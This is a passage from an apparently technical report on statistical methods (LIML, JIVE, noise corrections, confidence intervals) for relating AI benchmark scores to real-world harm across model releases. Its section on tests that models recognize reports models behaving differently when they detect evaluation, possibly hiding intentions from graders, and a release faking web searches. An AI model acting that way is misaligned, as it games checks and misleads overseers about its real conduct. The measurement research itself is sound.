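Besides being vulnerable to direct effects, LIML can be inconsistent when there are many instruments and some observations are noisier than others, as Hausman, Newey and colleagues (2012) show in *Instrumental variable estimation with heteroskedasticity and many instruments*. The table gives some of their simulation results for 800 observations and 30 instruments. The range is the width of the interval containing the middle 90 per cent of estimates.

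| Estimator | Median error, equal noise | Range, equal noise | Median error, unequal noise | Range, unequal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIML | 0.003 | 0.96 | −1.038 | 18.4 |
| JIVE | −0.014 | 1.20 | −0.016 | 1.7 |
| HFUL | 0.013 | 0.91 | 0.027 | 1.6 |

LIML does slightly better than JIVE when the noise is equal, as Davidson and MacKinnon found. When the noise is unequal, LIML is badly wrong and JIVE is hardly affected.

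LIML can remain consistent even when the noise is unequal. When the instruments indicate group membership, such as which experiment or release an observation belongs to, LIML is consistent if all the groups are the same size. It is also consistent if the noise in the treatment is related to the noise in the outcome in the same way for every observation. It can become inconsistent when that relationship differs between large and small groups. A developer might cause this by testing newer releases on more conversations and also changing how it grades them.

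Hausman and colleagues recommend HFUL, shown in the last row. It is a version of LIML that, like JIVE, never multiplies an observation by itself, with a small adjustment that prevents extreme estimates. They say it answers Davidson and MacKinnon's objection because it handles unequal noise, as JIVE does, and is no less precise than LIML when the noise is equal. With weaker instruments and equal noise, its range was 2.4, compared with 5.0 for LIML and 6.8 for JIVE.

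However, HFUL does not solve the problem of direct effects. After leaving out each observation's product with itself, it subtracts a further amount, estimated from how well the points fit a line. If the true points don't lie on a line, this subtraction removes real variation, as LIML does.

LIML is also hard to interpret if the slope varies, for example because a coding benchmark predicts harm better for one family of models than for another. Yap notes that JIVE then estimates a weighted average of the slopes, but that LIML's result may not be an average of them.

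Total covariance, with the noise subtracted for each release, is therefore a sensible starting point for most comparisons across releases. It is the easiest method to use when some of the noise comes from graders, because the analyst can add the grader's variance and covariance to the amounts subtracted. If results for individual items are available, JIVE is a useful check on the noise from items. LIML assumes there are no direct effects, so it is better used as a check for them.

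### Composite indices

These corrections need a further adjustment when the score is a standardized index, such as several benchmarks combined into one measure of capability and rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2026) shows that the usual correction with instruments overshoots for such an index.

This is because noise increases the measured standard deviation. In the main example, each half of the benchmark has a true variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, so its measured standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. After standardizing, one unit of the index equals 1.41 points on the original scale. The naive slope for a standardized half is 0.2/1.41 = 0.14. The split-half correction divides this slope by the correlation between the two halves, 0.5, to give 0.28.

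That figure is correct for a change of 1.41 points. But someone reading the result would probably take one unit to mean one standard deviation of true capability, which is 1 point and goes with a change in harm of only 0.2. Jerzak and Jessee's correction gives this answer by dividing by the square root of the correlation instead:

corrected slope = naive slope for one half / √(correlation between halves)

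Here, the corrected estimate is 0.14/√0.5 = 0.20. They recommend repeating the calculation with the halves swapped, averaging the two results, and taking the median of these averages over many splits.

Researchers used a survey of 3,059 Americans to estimate how political knowledge, measured with four questions, relates to seeing voting as a duty. The slope was 0.42 without correction, 1.14 with the usual instrument correction and 0.62 with their own correction. A full statistical model of the knowledge questions and the outcome together gave 0.67, which suggests that the usual correction was much further from the true slope than no correction.

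The method assumes that the two halves measure the same thing with independent errors of about the same size. A composite of different benchmarks may not meet this assumption. If one half contains mostly coding tests and the other mostly biology tests, a low correlation may reflect differences in what releases are good at rather than noise in the scores. Dividing by the square root of that correlation would then make the slope too steep. Splitting the items within each benchmark is safer because both halves of the index then contain the same mix of abilities.

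## Whether the corrections are valid for model releases

Bibaut and colleagues derived their corrections for experiments that randomly assign users to versions of a service. Model releases don't reach users this way, so an analyst has to check the assumptions behind the corrections before relying on the slope they produce. How much a failed assumption matters depends on how the slope is used. It can be used descriptively, to summarize how scores and harm were related across past releases; predictively, to estimate the harm of a new release from its score; or causally, to estimate how harm would change if the developer altered a model in a way that moved its score.

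### Random assignment

Netflix shows the old and new versions of its service to randomly chosen users over the same days. The users can differ greatly from one experiment to the next. Bibaut and colleagues allow for this because each estimated effect compares two groups within a single experiment.

Treating the change from one release to the next as such an effect makes the older release the control group, but the two groups of users come from different dates. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from periods that don't overlap: 7 August to 11 November 2025 for GPT-5, 12 November to 9 December for GPT-5.1, 11 December to 31 January 2026 for GPT-5.2, and 12 to 26 March for GPT-5.4. New applications, world events, third-party tools and the time of year can change what people ask for between releases, and the developer may change the system prompt or the safeguards when it changes the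 model.

Measured harm can rise even when a newer release is safer. Suppose 1 per cent of requests to an older release are risky and it mishandles 0.5 per cent of those. The formula that Yu and colleagues proposed then gives 5 incidents per 100,000 requests. A newer release mishandles only 0.4 per cent of risky requests, so it would cause 4 incidents per 100,000 on the same traffic. But by then users have found new things to try and 2 per cent of requests are risky, so it causes 8.

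Williams and colleagues give some idea of how large this effect can be. They used the same software to have GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's period and from its own. In the most affected category of misbehaviour, the rates for the two periods differed by a factor of about 2.5. Some of that difference may be sampling noise, but none of it is due to a change of model, because GPT-5.4 wrote the continuations in both cases.

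Correcting for noise doesn't help here, because the harm rates would still be 5 and 8 with unlimited data. When applied to releases, the corrections recover the true covariance across that particular history, which mixes the effects of the models with those of users, dates and safeguards. That is enough to describe the history, but all three estimators require random assignment for causal inference, and ordinary releases don't have it.

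### No direct effects

LIML assumes that a release has no direct effects, meaning effects on harm through routes the benchmark does not measure. In an experiment, this would mean a change to the service affects subscriptions only through the quick metric. For releases, it would mean two models with the same score always cause the same amount of harm under the same conditions.

Tests of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, make this hard to believe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B scored almost the same on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 33.3 and 33.2 per cent. But on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, their safety scores were 0.81 and 0.24, where 1 is the safest.

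In a larger set of models, Wang and colleagues adjusted safety rankings for capability and then measured how much of the remaining variation depended on which company had made the model. The company accounted for about a third of it on a test of blackmail and leaking, and more than half on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. These shares are rough because each company contributed only a few models. Still, developers evidently do things that change safety without changing scores on knowledge tests.

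Successive releases from one developer show the same thing. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for help from people whose circumstances rule out the usual advice, such as refugees without papers. An AI judge gave each answer ratings from 1 to 5, including one for whether the person could do what the model recommends, which they call Capability, and one for how safe the advice is to follow.

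| Change of model | Capability | Safety (average) | Physical safety | Social safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol | +1.42 | +0.49 | +0.75 | +0.23 |

The Claude models gained 24 per cent on Capability and nothing on safety. The GPT models gained on both, but physical safety improved about three times as much as social safety, which covers punishment by a family, employer or community. No single slope fits all of these changes. The ratings are a judge's opinion of written advice and don't count injuries or arrests, so they show only that the assumption of a single slope fails between two kinds of score, though it would be surprising if it held between a score and real harm.

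*Identification and Inference with Many Invalid Instruments* (Kolesár, Chetty and colleagues, 2011) explains why LIML is so sensitive to this. LIML fits the data as if every group's effect on the outcome were the same multiple of its effect on the treatment. When direct effects break that pattern, they distort the estimated slope, as in the earlier example where 0.2 became 1.1. JIVE first predicts the treatment from group membership, without using the outcome, and then uses that one prediction as the instrument. The prediction has to be valid only as a whole, so the direct effects of individual groups can cancel out.

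Some statisticians have tried to make LIML valid by first selecting the instruments that have no direct effects, as in *On the instrumental variable estimation with many weak and invalid instruments* (2022). That paper's method also requires the noise to have the same variance for every observation. Applied to model releases, it would need a good number of versions that changed nothing relevant to harm except what the benchmark measures. A developer that retrains a model for safety before each release is unlikely to have any.

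### Direct effects unrelated to the score

Total covariance and JIVE can be valid despite direct effects under the INSIDE condition ("instrument strength independent of direct effect"), which comes from medical research that uses genetic variants as instruments. For releases, the condition means that versions with larger gains in score don't tend to have larger, or smaller, direct effects on harm.

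A short derivation shows what happens when the condition fails. Let s be a release's change in score, β the causal slope, and d the direct effect. The change in harm is

h = βs + d

Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives

Cov(s, h) = β × Var(s) + Cov(s, d)

and dividing by the variance of s gives the slope the analyst will find:

slope = β + Cov(s, d) / Var(s)

The last term is the leftover bias. Kolesár and colleagues obtain the same expression for corrected versions of two-stage least squares and JIVE as the sample grows. This bias contains no noise, so a noise correction cannot remove it, and adding more releases of the same kind does not change it.

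In an invented case with perfect measurements, a benchmark tests how accurately a model follows instructions. Each extra point prevents 0.5 incidents per 100,000 conversations because the model makes fewer mistakes. But the developer also gives its better models more tools, which create new ways to cause harm.

| Release | Change in score | Effect through accuracy | Direct effect of tools | Change in harm |
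|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | +4 | +2 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | −4 | +6 | +2 |

The changes in score have a variance of 5 and a covariance of 3.5 with the direct effects. The bias is 3.5/5 = 0.7, so the slope is −0.5 + 0.7 = +0.2. Higher scores therefore seem to increase harm, although greater accuracy reduces it. The total covariance estimator also gives 0.2, because the noise variance it subtracts is zero. JIVE gives 0.2 as well, and LIML gives 0.24 if the analyst assumes equal noise in the two variables. A developer that believed any of these estimates might hold back a training improvement that would raise scores by 4 points and prevent 2 incidents per 100,000.

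The bias can also hide a danger. Suppose each extra point on a hacking benchmark adds 0.5 incidents, but the developer puts stronger safeguards on its more capable releases, and these prevent 0.6 incidents per point. The estimated slope is then −0.1. The benchmark looks irrelevant to harm, and someone might propose dropping the safeguards because they don't realize the safeguards caused the low slope.

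Comparing estimators will not always reveal the problem. Bibaut and colleagues suggest treating a gap between the LIML and total covariance estimates as a sign of direct effects. But if the tools in the example had added exactly 0.7 incidents per point for every release, all four points would lie on a line with a slope of 0.2. Every estimator would give 0.2, so neither a gap nor scatter would reveal the direct effect.

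Random assignment of users does not guarantee the INSIDE condition either. If the changes that raise clicks most also annoy subscribers most, the condition fails even in a perfectly run experiment. Kolesár and colleagues discuss courts that assign defendants to judges at random, which lets researchers use the judge as an instrument for imprisonment. Judges may also affect defendants' later lives in other ways, such as through fines. JIVE still gives the effect of prison as long as judges' tendency to imprison is uncorrelated with their tendency to fine. This is more plausible than assuming that judges affect defendants only through prison, but Kolesár and colleagues warn that the two tendencies may well be correlated.

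The condition is harder to defend for model releases because one developer plans everything that goes into a release. A major version tends to combine more computing power, better training data and new tools, while a minor version may change little.

### How capability moves safety scores

General capability is the most likely link between scores and direct effects. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the tests so that the models' scores differed as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the test results. They then correlated the models' capability rankings with their rankings on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

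| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing despite manipulation | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (three fields) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

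For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By this measure, ETHICS and TruthfulQA measure capability as much as the capability tests do. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, and Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

The table also shows how the INSIDE condition can fail. The models that did well on TruthfulQA mostly had more knowledge of weapons too. An analyst who compared TruthfulQA scores with misuse across those models could find that higher scores go with more misuse, only because capability raises both. If the harm were instead users acting on false information, higher scores might appear to reduce it greatly, and part of that apparent effect could again be due to capability.

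Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer tests, though it depended on the scoring. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. The correlation was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly labeled safe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time gets an F1 of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models scored, so a release could gain on this metric just by labeling more records unsafe.

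The link between capability and behaviour varied by test. Across 20 models, those with higher scores on MMLU and GPQA also completed more customer-service tasks (correlation +0.60). Across 21 models, higher-scoring models more often chose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (correlation between capability and safety −0.44), and they resisted jailbreaks about as well as lower-scoring ones (+0.08). Wang and colleagues stress that none of these tests estimates harm in deployment and that the correlations are not causal. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that capability has the same effect on every kind of harm, or no effect on any.

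An analyst can add capability to the regression as a second variable. In the four-release example, a perfect measure of the tools' effect would bring the slope back to −0.5, but a real measure of capability covers only part of what changes between releases. Wang and colleagues adjusted for MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge but not planning or tool use, so any harm that comes through those two abilities is still counted as a direct effect. The largest correlation left after their adjustment was 0.72, between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation mainly shows that two tests of the same behaviour agree.

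### Tests that models recognize

The corrections treat measurement error as random noise that averages to zero for every release. The amount of noise can differ between releases, but measurements must not be consistently too high or too low for some releases and not for others.

Models may break this rule by behaving differently when they detect a test. Williams and colleagues took transcripts of GPT-5.2 working on several kinds of traditional test and had a separate copy of the model judge whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of them as tests, depending on the kind of test, compared with 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often simple, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Some of the misclassified real conversations were easy to mistake for tests because they involved homework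 or users trying out the model's abilities.

In 62 to 76 per cent of alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how someone might be checking its work. It did so in 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

Researchers disagree about how often recognizing a test leads a model to behave better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that recognition affects behaviour. In one study, adding or deleting thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Across models, saying that a situation looks like a test often goes with safer behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that such statements have little effect on what reasoning models do.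 It also cites a finding that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

A gap between how models behave in tests and in real use mainly distorts predictions of harm when it differs between releases. If every model gave half as many unsafe answers in tests as in real use, the slope would double, but it would still predict harm correctly. However, there is reason to expect the gap to differ. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of all six models it examined, and it cites evidence that this awareness grows with model size. It also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

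Suppose each successive release is worse in real use but better at recognizing tests:

| Release | Unsafe answers in real use (%) | Unsafe answers in tests (%) | Harm per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 50 |

Harm rises by 5 for each extra percentage point of unsafe answers in real use, but the slope against test scores is −15. Adding test items would make the −15 more precise without bringing it closer to 5, because the new items would also look like tests. None of the three corrections removes the gap, because it isn't sampling noise and it affects all of a release's items together. The −15 slope describes how harm varied with test scores, but it isn't a reliable guide to how harm varied with the models' real conduct.

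Measurements of harm can have a similar error. Williams and colleagues often rely on a model's written reasoning to infer its intent when detecting deception in real conversations. They caution that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. If so, the graders would miss more misbehaviour in newer releases, and harm would seem to fall as capability rose.

### A relationship that stays the same

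A slope estimated from past releases helps predict the effect of the next release only if the relationship still holds. Netflix makes the same assumption about its next experiment, but it runs thousands of experiments a year, so it can refit the line often, and its changes are small. Bibaut and colleagues show that when effects are small, the slope is a reasonable summary even of a curved relationship, because a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. A major model release can move much further along the curve. If models can't complete a working attack until they score 60 on a hacking benchmark, a line fitted to releases that scored between 20 and 50 will be flat and won't predict the harm from a model that scores 65.

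Developers can also change the relationship between scores and harm by training towards the benchmark. Suppose harm in past releases was 10 plus twice the percentage of unsafe answers. A developer then trains its next model on prompts like the benchmark's, and unsafe answers fall from 10 to 5 per cent. The formula predicts that harm will fall from 30 to 20, but if the training hardly affects answers to other kinds of prompt, harm might fall only to 28. This can happen without the developer or the model intending to cheat. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 finding that what models learn about evaluations during training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention being tested.

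What a benchmark measures can also change as models improve. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI, a set of language questions chosen to be difficult for the best models of its time, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.82.

A correlation can shift with the choice of models. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking, then tested 19 more models. The correlation was +0.07 among the added models and −0.16 across all 40 usable models. Adding these models also raised the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks from +0.08 to +0.34. The uncertainty is wide enough that chance could explain both shifts, but treating the first figures as constants would have been overconfident.

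A new release can also misbehave in a way that no earlier one did. GPT-5.1, for example, used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. A line fitted to earlier releases could not have predicted the rate of this behavior, because nobody had yet defined a category for it.

Finally, the slope applies only to the testing procedure used to estimate it. According to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, a model's safety score depends on how it is tested. A developer that changes its prompts or grader therefore has to rescore earlier releases the new way before using the old slope.

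### Forecasting without a causal slope

A developer can predict how much harm its next release will do without knowing the causal slope, just as a falling barometer helps predict storms without causing them. In the example with tools, the slope of +0.2 is a biased estimate of the effect of accuracy because it includes the effect of tools, but a forecast for the next release should include that effect too. If a fifth release gains 10 points, the line predicts 2 more incidents per 100,000. The higher accuracy would prevent 5, and tools would add about 7 if they keep growing along with scores as they did before, so the prediction is correct on average.

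Even the correction for noise can make forecasts worse if the corrected slope is applied directly to a new release's measured score, because that score also contains the noise that flattens the naive slope. In the main example of the previous section, the true slope was 0.2, the naive slope was 0.13, and a third of the measured variance in scores was noise. If a new release scores 3 points above average, about 1 of those points is probably luck, so its true score is likely to be 2 points above average and its expected harm 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 above average. The naive slope gives about the same answer (0.13 × 3 ≈ 0.4), while the corrected slope applied to the measured score gives 0.6.

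The analyst should still remove any noise that the scores share with the harm rates, because luck common to both says nothing about the harm that users will go on to experience. The slope for a forecast is therefore

(naive covariance − noise covariance) / measured variance of scores

For releases P, Q and R, this slope is 31.2/7.6 = 4.1, compared with a naive slope of 4.4 and a fully corrected slope of 5.6. The 4.1 slope applies if the developer tests the new release about as thoroughly as the old ones. If the new score is much more precise, the right slope is closer to 5.6.

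Forecasting requires the relationship between scores and harm to stay stable. Suppose the developer gains the same 10 points through better training alone and adds no tools. Harm then falls by 5, while the line still predicts a rise of 2. The four earlier releases could not have revealed this, because better scores and more tools had always come together. The barometer is less exposed to this problem because nobody is trying to improve its readings. Once a company uses a benchmark to decide what it may release, its staff have a reason to raise the score in whatever way is easiest, which may not be how it rose in the past.

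Only later releases can test whether the relationship still holds, however closely it fits past ones. The developer has to record its prediction before it sees the new harm data, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, and then compare the two. Even a successful prediction supports the relationship only for releases that differ from their predecessors in the usual ways.

### What each estimator needs

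| Assumption | Total covariance | JIVE | LIML | Do releases meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | For causal use | For causal use | For causal use | No |
| No direct effects | Not needed | Not needed | For every use | Almost certainly not |
| INSIDE condition | For causal use | For causal use | Not sufficient | Unlikely |
| Known sampling noise | Its amount | Not needed | Its relative sizes | Partly, with item-level data and several graders |
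| Same behaviour in tests and in use | To read scores as real conduct | To read scores as real conduct | To read scores as real conduct | Doubtful |
| Stable relationship | For predictive use | For predictive use | For predictive use | Unknown until later releases |

Total covariance and JIVE are valid for describing how a set of past releases' scores on a particular test were related to their measured harm, provided the analyst has accounted for errors that graders share. LIML is a poor choice even for this, because it requires all the true points to lie on a line.

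A developer can reasonably use the line to predict harm from benchmark scores on a trial basis, with the forecasting slope rather than the fully corrected one. The developer should drop the line, or at least refit it, when a release has new tools, a different kind of training or a score outside the range of earlier releases.

A developer cannot conclude from past releases that raising a score will reduce harm, or that a capability is harmless because harm did not rise with it. Total covariance and JIVE would give a causal slope only if users were randomly assigned to releases and other changes between releases were uncorrelated with the score.

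## What a small number of releases can show

JIVE and total covariance converge on the true slope as the number of experiments grows. Netflix has enough experiments to rely on this convergence, but far fewer model releases have comparable harm data. The published uplift trials cover at most three models per task, and Williams and colleagues compared four GPT-5 releases. A developer that had kept consistent logs for years might have data on a few dozen releases.

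Having few releases would be a problem even if a developer could measure each one perfectly. Bibaut and colleagues define the true slope as the slope across the experiments that took place. A developer with perfect measurements of nine releases would know that slope exactly, but not how well it applies to a tenth release, because a different nine could have given a different slope.

### Sample size and power

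The usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation r is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(K − 3) for K independent releases. With nine releases and an observed correlation of 0, z is 0 and its standard error is about 1/√6 = 0.41. The 95 per cent interval for z runs from −0.80 to 0.80, which converts back to correlations from −0.66 to 0.66. A developer that observed no correlation across nine releases therefore could not rule out a fairly strong one in either direction.

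Power is the chance that a study will detect a real relationship. To have 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an analyst needs about (2.802/z)² + 3 releases, where z is the Fisher transformation of the true correlation. For a true correlation of 0.2, z is 0.2027 and the analyst needs about 194 releases.

| Independent releases | 95% interval if the observed correlation is 0 | True correlation detectable with 80% power |
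|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.88 to 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 9 | −0.66 to 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 20 | −0.44 to 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 40 | −0.31 to 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 78 | −0.22 to 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 194 | −0.14 to 0.14 | 0.20 |

The table includes 78 because Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models perform on safety tests, has 78 model reports. The tracker doesn't measure harm, so an analyst would still need a harm rate for every model. Some of its benchmarks cover fewer models: 54 for resisting requests for help with chemical weapons, and 20 for reward hacking (cheating to complete a task).

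Testing many benchmarks on a few releases makes false discoveries likely. With nine releases, a correlation has to exceed 0.67 to be statistically significant. If none of the tracker's 17 benchmarks were related to harm, and their results were independent of one another, there would still be a 58 per cent chance of at least one significant correlation. A real correlation of 0.2 would be significant only about 8 per cent of the time, and when it was, the estimate would be more than three times too large.

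Measurement noise increases the number of releases needed. With perfect measurements, detecting a true correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 releases. If the score and the harm rate each have a reliability of 0.5 and their noise is independent, the expected correlation falls to 0.25, and detecting it requires about 123 releases.

### Releases from the same developer

These figures assume that every release adds independent information. Releases from one developer often share training data and safety methods, so a second release adds less than the first. The five newest reports in Gray Swan's tracker, dated 10 to 18 November 2026, cover three versions of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 and two of OpenAI's GPT-6.2.

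If each developer has m releases, the effective number of releases is roughly

K / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Each release contributes one product to the covariance, its difference from the average score times its difference from the average harm rate. Here ρ is the correlation between these products for two releases from the same developer. With eight releases from each of five developers and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number of independent releases is 40/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 9. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0 is then about −0.66 to 0.66, compared with −0.31 to 0.31 if all 40 releases were independent.

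A ρ of 0.5 implies very similar releases. If scores and harm are unrelated, ρ is about the correlation between two releases' scores multiplied by the correlation between their harm rates, so for ρ to be 0.5, both correlations would have to be about 0.7. If both were 0.5, ρ would be 0.25 and the effective number would be about 15. Wang and colleagues found differences between companies on safety tests, which make 15 at least as plausible as 9.

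More releases from the same five developers would add little information. With a ρ of 0.5, 400 releases from them would count as only about 10 independent releases, while 40 releases from 20 developers would count as about 27. Training data shared between developers reduces the number further. If two of the five developers used data so similar that their 16 releases resembled one another as closely as releases from a single developer do, the original 40 releases would count as about 7.

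Comparing changes between a developer's successive releases removes the effect of anything that stays constant for that developer. But changes are noisier than levels, so the correction for noise becomes more important and, with few releases, less stable.

### Dividing by a number near zero

The corrected variance in the denominator can come out close to zero, a problem also raised in the dispute over JIVE. This happens often when reliability is low and there are few releases.

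The earlier safety benchmark had a true variance of 2.25 and a noise variance of 2.17, so its measured variance should be about 4.42. With nine releases, the standard error of the measured variance is about half its value, or 2.2. If the measured scores follow a normal distribution, even an analyst who knows the noise variance exactly and subtracts it will get a negative result about 14 per cent of the time, which reverses the sign of the slope. About 10 per cent of the time, the result will be positive but less than a quarter of the true variance, which makes the slope more than four times too steep even if the covariance is exactly right. Neither is likely with 100 releases.

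Medical researchers see the same instability in Mendelian randomization, which uses genetic variants as instruments. *Debiased Inverse-Variance Weighted Estimator in Two-Sample Summary-Data Mendelian Randomization* (Ye, Shao and Kang, 2019) tests a correction that, like total covariance, subtracts the noise variance from the denominator. In one simulation with 2,000 weak variants and a true effect of 0.4, the uncorrected estimates averaged 0.196. The corrected ones averaged 0.400, with a standard deviation of 0.05. When the researchers kept only variants that had looked strong in a separate dataset, too little information remained to keep the corrected estimates stable. Two of the 10,000 estimates were above 40 or below −20, and those two raised the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.62.

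Li and Ni studied the textbook correction for a correlation, which divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. They applied it to two difficulty scores for training images, and in 70 of 100 image classes it returned correlations above 1 or below −1. The largest was about 24,000. They also proved that the correction's expected squared error is infinite, even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs. This happens because reliability estimates just above zero, though rare, cause extremely large errors. Clipping the result to between −1 and 1 makes the error finite but does not make the estimate good.

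Their alternative is a rule that corrects the correlation only if both reliabilities are clearly above zero. Otherwise, it returns the uncorrected correlation and labels it as such. When it corrects, it divides by the upper end of each reliability's plausible range, which makes the correction smaller. With 50 units, each measured three times, the rule can multiply a correlation by at most 2.12.

The next table gives mean squared errors from their simulations, in which the true correlation was 0.4 and both reliabilities were 0.2. Each unit corresponds to a release.

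| Units | Uncorrected | Textbook correction, clipped | Li and Ni's rule | How often the rule declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.048 | 12% |

Noise shrinks the correlation from 0.4 to about 0.08, so the uncorrected estimate is about 0.32 too low on average. This bias accounts for nearly all of the estimate's mean squared error (0.32² ≈ 0.10) and does not shrink as units are added. The textbook correction removes most of the bias, but with 50 units its estimates vary so much that its error is more than four times that of the uncorrected estimate. With 500 units, both corrections have less error than the uncorrected estimate, and the rule has less than half as much.

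With 50 units and a true correlation of zero, the clipped correction raised the error from 0.02 to 0.57, so an analyst using it could easily report a strong relationship where none existed. When the true correlation was 0.8, however, the uncorrected estimate had an error of 0.43. The rule reduced this only to 0.42, while a method that chose its correction by simulation reduced it to 0.29.

A developer that can't get more releases can still test each one more thoroughly. *Comparing Two-Sample IV Estimators under Weak Instruments* (Tse, 2026) shows that when the number of instruments is fixed and the samples grow, corrected and uncorrected estimates both converge on the true effect and become equally precise. In smaller samples, the corrected estimate can vary more because its denominator is unstable. The theory assumes no direct effects, but its lesson about noise still applies here. With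 nine releases, extra test items and conversations are safer than a large correction.

### Intervals that allow for weak data

The usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, is always finite, even when the data contain almost no information about the slope. In an extra simulation, Yap found that a standard test based on JIVE could reject the true value every time, so the corresponding confidence intervals would never have contained it.

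Fieller's method gives a more reliable interval for a ratio. Suppose the corrected covariance is 3, with a standard error of 1, and the corrected variance of the scores is 2, so the slope is 1.5. The method keeps every candidate slope b for which 3 − 2b is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. It never divides by the estimated variance. The table shows the results for two possible values of the variance's standard error, assuming the errors in the covariance and variance are independent.

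| Standard error of the variance | Usual 95% interval | Fieller 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.03 to 3.0 | 0.46 to 7.3 |
| 1.2 | −0.52 to 3.5 | Above 0.41 or below −8.2 |

In the second row, the estimated variance is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the true variance could be almost zero. A variance close to zero would make the slope enormous, with a sign that depends on whether the variance is positive or negative. A true variance can't be negative, so an analyst could discard the negative slopes, but the interval would still have no upper limit. The interval should be unbounded here, because if the true scores did not vary, no amount of harm data would reveal the slope.

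The Anderson-Rubin method (1949) applies the same idea to several instruments or releases at once. For each candidate slope b, the analyst subtracts b times the score from each release's harm rate. If b is correct and there are no direct effects, the remainders should differ between releases only because of noise. The analyst squares each remainder's distance from the weighted average of them all, divides by that remainder's noise variance, and adds up the results. The interval contains every b for which this total is no larger than chance would produce. According to *Weak instruments in multivariable Mendelian randomization* (2024), the test remains valid however weak the instruments are. Wang and Kang (2019), in *Weak-Instrument Robust Tests in Two-Sample Summary-Data Mendelian Randomization*, adapted it to estimates from two separate samples, as is the case when scores come from a benchmark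 and harm rates from real conversations.

For releases P, Q and R, the corrected slope was 5.6. Using the earlier noise estimates, the 95 per cent Anderson-Rubin interval runs from 1.8 to about 32. At 98 per cent confidence the interval has no upper limit, because at that level the three releases' true scores could all be the same. These intervals assume that the true points lie exactly on a line. If other causes typically move harm by 5 incidents per 100,000 in either direction, the 95 per cent interval widens to between 0.2 and 33.

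The Anderson-Rubin interval can also be empty, meaning that no slope fits the data. *Weak instruments in multivariable Mendelian randomization* treats this as a sign that the instruments' results differ by more than noise can explain. When Yap applied existing methods to real data, one method gave an unbounded interval for the quarter-of-birth study of schooling, and another gave an empty interval for a study of criminal prosecution.

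Since releases almost certainly have direct effects, an empty interval is likely once the noise is small. The analyst can then add the variance of the direct effects to the noise variance of harm, as in the last calculation for P, Q and R. Ye and colleagues estimate this extra variance from the scatter that noise doesn't explain, assuming that the direct effects average zero and are unrelated to the instruments' strength. This is feasible with 1,119 genetic variants, but three releases are too few for a useful estimate.

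A valid interval may still be too wide to help. In Li and Ni's simulations with a reliability of 0.2, a Fieller-type interval for the correlation had an average width of about 1.9, nearly as wide as the full range from −1 to 1.

### When to correct

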